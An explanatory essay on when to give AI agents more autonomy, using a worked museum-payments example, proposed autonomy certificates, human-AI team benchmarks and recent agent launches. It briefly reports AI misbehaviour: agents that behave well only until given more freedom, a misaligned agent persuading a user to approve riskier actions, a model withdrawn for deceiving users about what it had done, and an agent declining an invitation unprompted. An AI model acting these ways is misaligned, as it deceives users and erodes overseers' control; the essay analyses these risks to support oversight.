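The Singapore contributors call their findings exploratory, and they don't specify how reliable an agent has to be. They also leave out agents that work as their engineers intended but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent's good record could be misleading, because the agent might behave well only until it had more freedom.

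Zhu and Cai propose a similar rule, which they call "justified delegation". An agent should get a task only if there is evidence that it is competent at that task, stays within its permissions, reveals what it changed, and can return to a safe state when something goes wrong. A very capable agent may therefore deserve less authority than a weaker one if its actions are harder to verify.

### One agent, two kinds of action

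Suppose a museum's accounts office uses an agent to update supplier records, such as delivery addresses, and to pay invoices. For three months an employee approves every action, and each approval costs about $2 in working time.

| | Record updates | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in three months | 600 | 300 |
| Errors the employee found | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of an error | $20 to restore the record | $4,000, rarely recovered |
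| Highest plausible error rate | 1.3% | 1% |
| Average loss per unchecked action at that rate | $0.26 | $40 |

The "highest plausible" error rate is the rate at which an agent would have only about a 5% chance of producing a record this good. An agent with a 1% error rate, for instance, has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of making 300 correct payments in a row.

The museum should give the agent more freedom with updates, even though the agent has a better record on payments. Checking an update costs $2 and saves at most about 26 cents, so the employee can stop approving updates and review the week's changes on Fridays instead. Among Feng and colleagues' user roles, the employee moves from approver towards observer for updates and remains an approver for payments.

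Changes to a supplier's bank details still need approval. They are easy to reverse, but if the new details are wrong, the next payment would go to the wrong account. The museum has to consider whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

By the same cautious standard, the museum would need about 6,000 correct payments in a row before it could drop approval for all payments. At 100 a month, that would take five years, and the model would have changed many times by then. A spending limit would let the museum grant some autonomy sooner. Zhu and Cai recommend permissions that name the allowed operation, cap its value, expire on a set date, and can be canceled. The museum could let the agent pay invoices of up to $100 to existing suppliers, with a monthly total of $500. Even at a 1% error rate, the average loss would be at most $1 per payment, which is less than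 the cost of having a person check it. This assumes that the agent is no worse at small invoices than at large ones.

The record also depends on how carefully the employee checks payments, since an employee who approved everything unread would give any agent a perfect record. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the employee noticed wrong payments at that rate, a record of 300 apparently correct payments would still be consistent with an error rate of about 7%. Before relaxing approval, the museum could plant a few false invoices to see how many the employee catches.

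Even an attentive employee can't record failures that haven't had a chance to happen. If nobody sent a forged invoice during the trial, the museum doesn't know how the agent would handle one. Deliberate tests can cover the dangers people think of, and a spending limit reduces the damage from those they miss.

### Autonomy certificates

The museum has to gather its own evidence. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body do some of this work by issuing autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The procedure has five steps:

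1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a particular setting.
2. The developer submits the case, along with a working copy of the agent.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests. If the agent behaves as the case describes, the body issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
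4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, so that other developers, and other agents, can read it.
5. If the tools, model or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate. Minor changes could get a faster review.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could issue the certificates. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient, and developers could take their agents to whichever issuer was least strict.

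Buyers might also misread the certificates. A level 2 certificate would show that an agent works closely with its user, but the agent could still be bad at its job. Feng and colleagues see a more modest use for the levels, which is to help testers decide what to examine. Testers would look at long-term planning in an agent at level 4 or 5, and at how an agent at level 2 or 3 decides when to consult the user.

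A single autonomy level also suits the museum's agent badly. Its certificate would have to allow for the agent's freedom with updates, so it would not show that the agent needs approval for payments. Separate certificates for each type of action would be more informative. An outside body could then verify that the agent always stops before it pays, which is the claim that matters most to the museum.

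Certificates can't ensure that the user pays attention when the agent does stop. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, and its certificate would still be accurate.

Renewal may be the biggest practical problem. OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent that always used the latest model would have needed a new certificate within about two months, and another if it gained a new tool. Frequent renewals would push issuers to review quickly, even though a change that looks minor can alter when an agent asks for help.

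### Scoring people and AI together

Most benchmarks score an AI system on tasks it does alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this steers developers towards replacing people. Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline, so developers get no credit for an agent that asks good questions or helps its user learn.

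Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The name comes from the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes three necessary parts: a rule for who takes part and with what training, an interface that determines what the person and the AI can see and do, and a scoring method. The score depends on how much computing and human time the team uses:

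Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance with model *i*, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends. Setting L to zero gives the AI's performance on its own, and setting K to zero gives the person's. Evaluators can also work out how much each extra minute of human time adds to the team's performance.

Suppose two models get the following scores with the same computing budget.

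| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 85 | 82 |
| 20 minutes | 88 | 83 |

Suppose each point is worth $2 and each minute of the person's time costs $1. Model B is worth $156 alone and $154 with ten minutes of help, so it should work alone. Model A is worth $140 alone, $160 with ten minutes of help and $156 with twenty. The best choice is A with ten minutes of help, although an ordinary benchmark would rank B first because it only tests the models working alone.

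The same scores could show when to grant more autonomy. If a new version of B scored 84 alone, it would be worth $168, and the person could leave it to work. Centaur evaluations would supply some of the figures missing from Zou and colleagues' formula for the best amount of human involvement. But they measure average performance, so they could miss a rare disaster, as the museum's trial could.

There is already some evidence that solo scores miss part of what makes a good partner. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark and uses it to score 19 models as teammates on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. General capability predicted much of their scores, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points.

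Safety depends on whether the person catches the agent's mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends judging how reliable people and AI are together. Suppose one agent misses 5% of dangers and its supervisor catches half of those, so the team misses 2.5%. An agent that misses 8% is worse alone, but if its supervisor catches four fifths of those, the team misses only 1.6%.

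These tests are harder to run than ordinary benchmarks because human participants cost money, vary in skill and make results difficult to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share platforms and recruit participants through crowd work. They would keep solo benchmarks for quick screening, use simulated users while developing a system, and save tests with real people for systems close to deployment. That order makes sense because simulated users imitate real ones poorly. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that evaluators still need a way to measure this.

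Their proposed first test would compare four conditions on real software problems: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns at their own pace. It would measure the results, the time taken, how often people were right to accept or override the AI, and whether they solved problems better or worse without it afterwards. The last measure could detect the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

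*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition that already covers part of this design. Over ten days in October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams worked on data science problems using any AI tools they liked. The organisers then used the same scoring for AI systems working alone, to estimate where each would have ranked among the teams. The comparison doesn't include people working without AI, so it can't separate what the tools contributed from the teams' own skill. Stanford's lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

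### Whether companies will wait

Competition makes it hard to delay granting agents more autonomy. Suppose two companies would both prefer to wait until agents are more reliable. If only one waits, the other signs up the customers, who may be reluctant to replace an assistant that already knows their calendar and habits. Each company has a reason to launch early, whatever the other does. A rule that applied to both would remove that reason, and so would customers who refused to buy uncertified agents.

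In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heavily promoted Muse, an agent for consumers. OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the following week. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Despite the competition with Meta, OpenAI withheld that model and launched Dots with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned.

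How the companies make money may also affect how often their agents ask for approval. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta would lose revenue whenever a user abandoned a purchase at an approval prompt. OpenAI charges a subscription for Dots, so it has less direct reason to hurry users through a purchase.

Dots show that an agent can take more initiative while still needing approval for some actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot may notice that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper and check the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only after the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval. As in the museum's arrangement, the agent can look things up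 freely, but there is a check before money moves. Some cases are less clear. One journalist's Dot declined a radio show's invitation because it clashed with his schedule. No money was involved, but the show could easily have booked someone else before he changed his mind.

OpenAI attributed the extension of Dots to cheaper subscriptions in December to improvements in efficiency, not to a record of reliability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz that the first release was limited because Dots need a lot of computing, and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI increased the number of users in stages, which is different from giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable.

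Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, takes a firmer position, ranking human control above autonomy and above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's report that month. Under the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it was a statement of intent, whereas Dots and Muse were products. The code is also compatible with those products, since an agent can obey every instruction to stop and still do most of its work unattended. Its ranking of priorities doesn't determine when a developer may remove an approval prompt.

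Not all trends in how people use AI are towards autonomy, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of tasks that the company's software classified as augmenting people, rather than automating their work, rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%. The figures describe how people worked with the AI, and don't show that people did better by working that way.

### What waiting costs, and what it produces

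Waiting to grant autonomy also means giving up benefits, but granting it in stages limits the loss. If the museum kept approving everything, it would spend $400 a month checking updates for almost no gain. Continuing to check payments costs only $200 a month, which is little compared with the $4,000 mistakes it guards against. The objection is stronger where delay does serious harm, as King argues it does in medical research. But developers could first let agents do harmless steps without approval, such as searching the literature or running simulations, and still require approval for dangerous experiments.

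Collaboration may also help agents become more autonomous, because each user correction can become training data. Zou and colleagues recommend collecting interaction logs, preferences and critiques so that agents can keep learning and build expertise. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish records of people working with AI, including failed sessions. A developer could use the same records to train an agent that no longer needs those corrections.

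Whether this counts against the priority claim depends on what "before" means. If collaboration is a stage toward reliable autonomy, the data are one of its benefits. If the aim is for people to keep their roles permanently, developers who train agents on the data could undermine that aim. The museum's employee might reasonably hesitate to explain every mistake to an agent that could take over the job. An employer who wants honest corrections may have to promise something in return, such as a say in which tasks the agent takes over.
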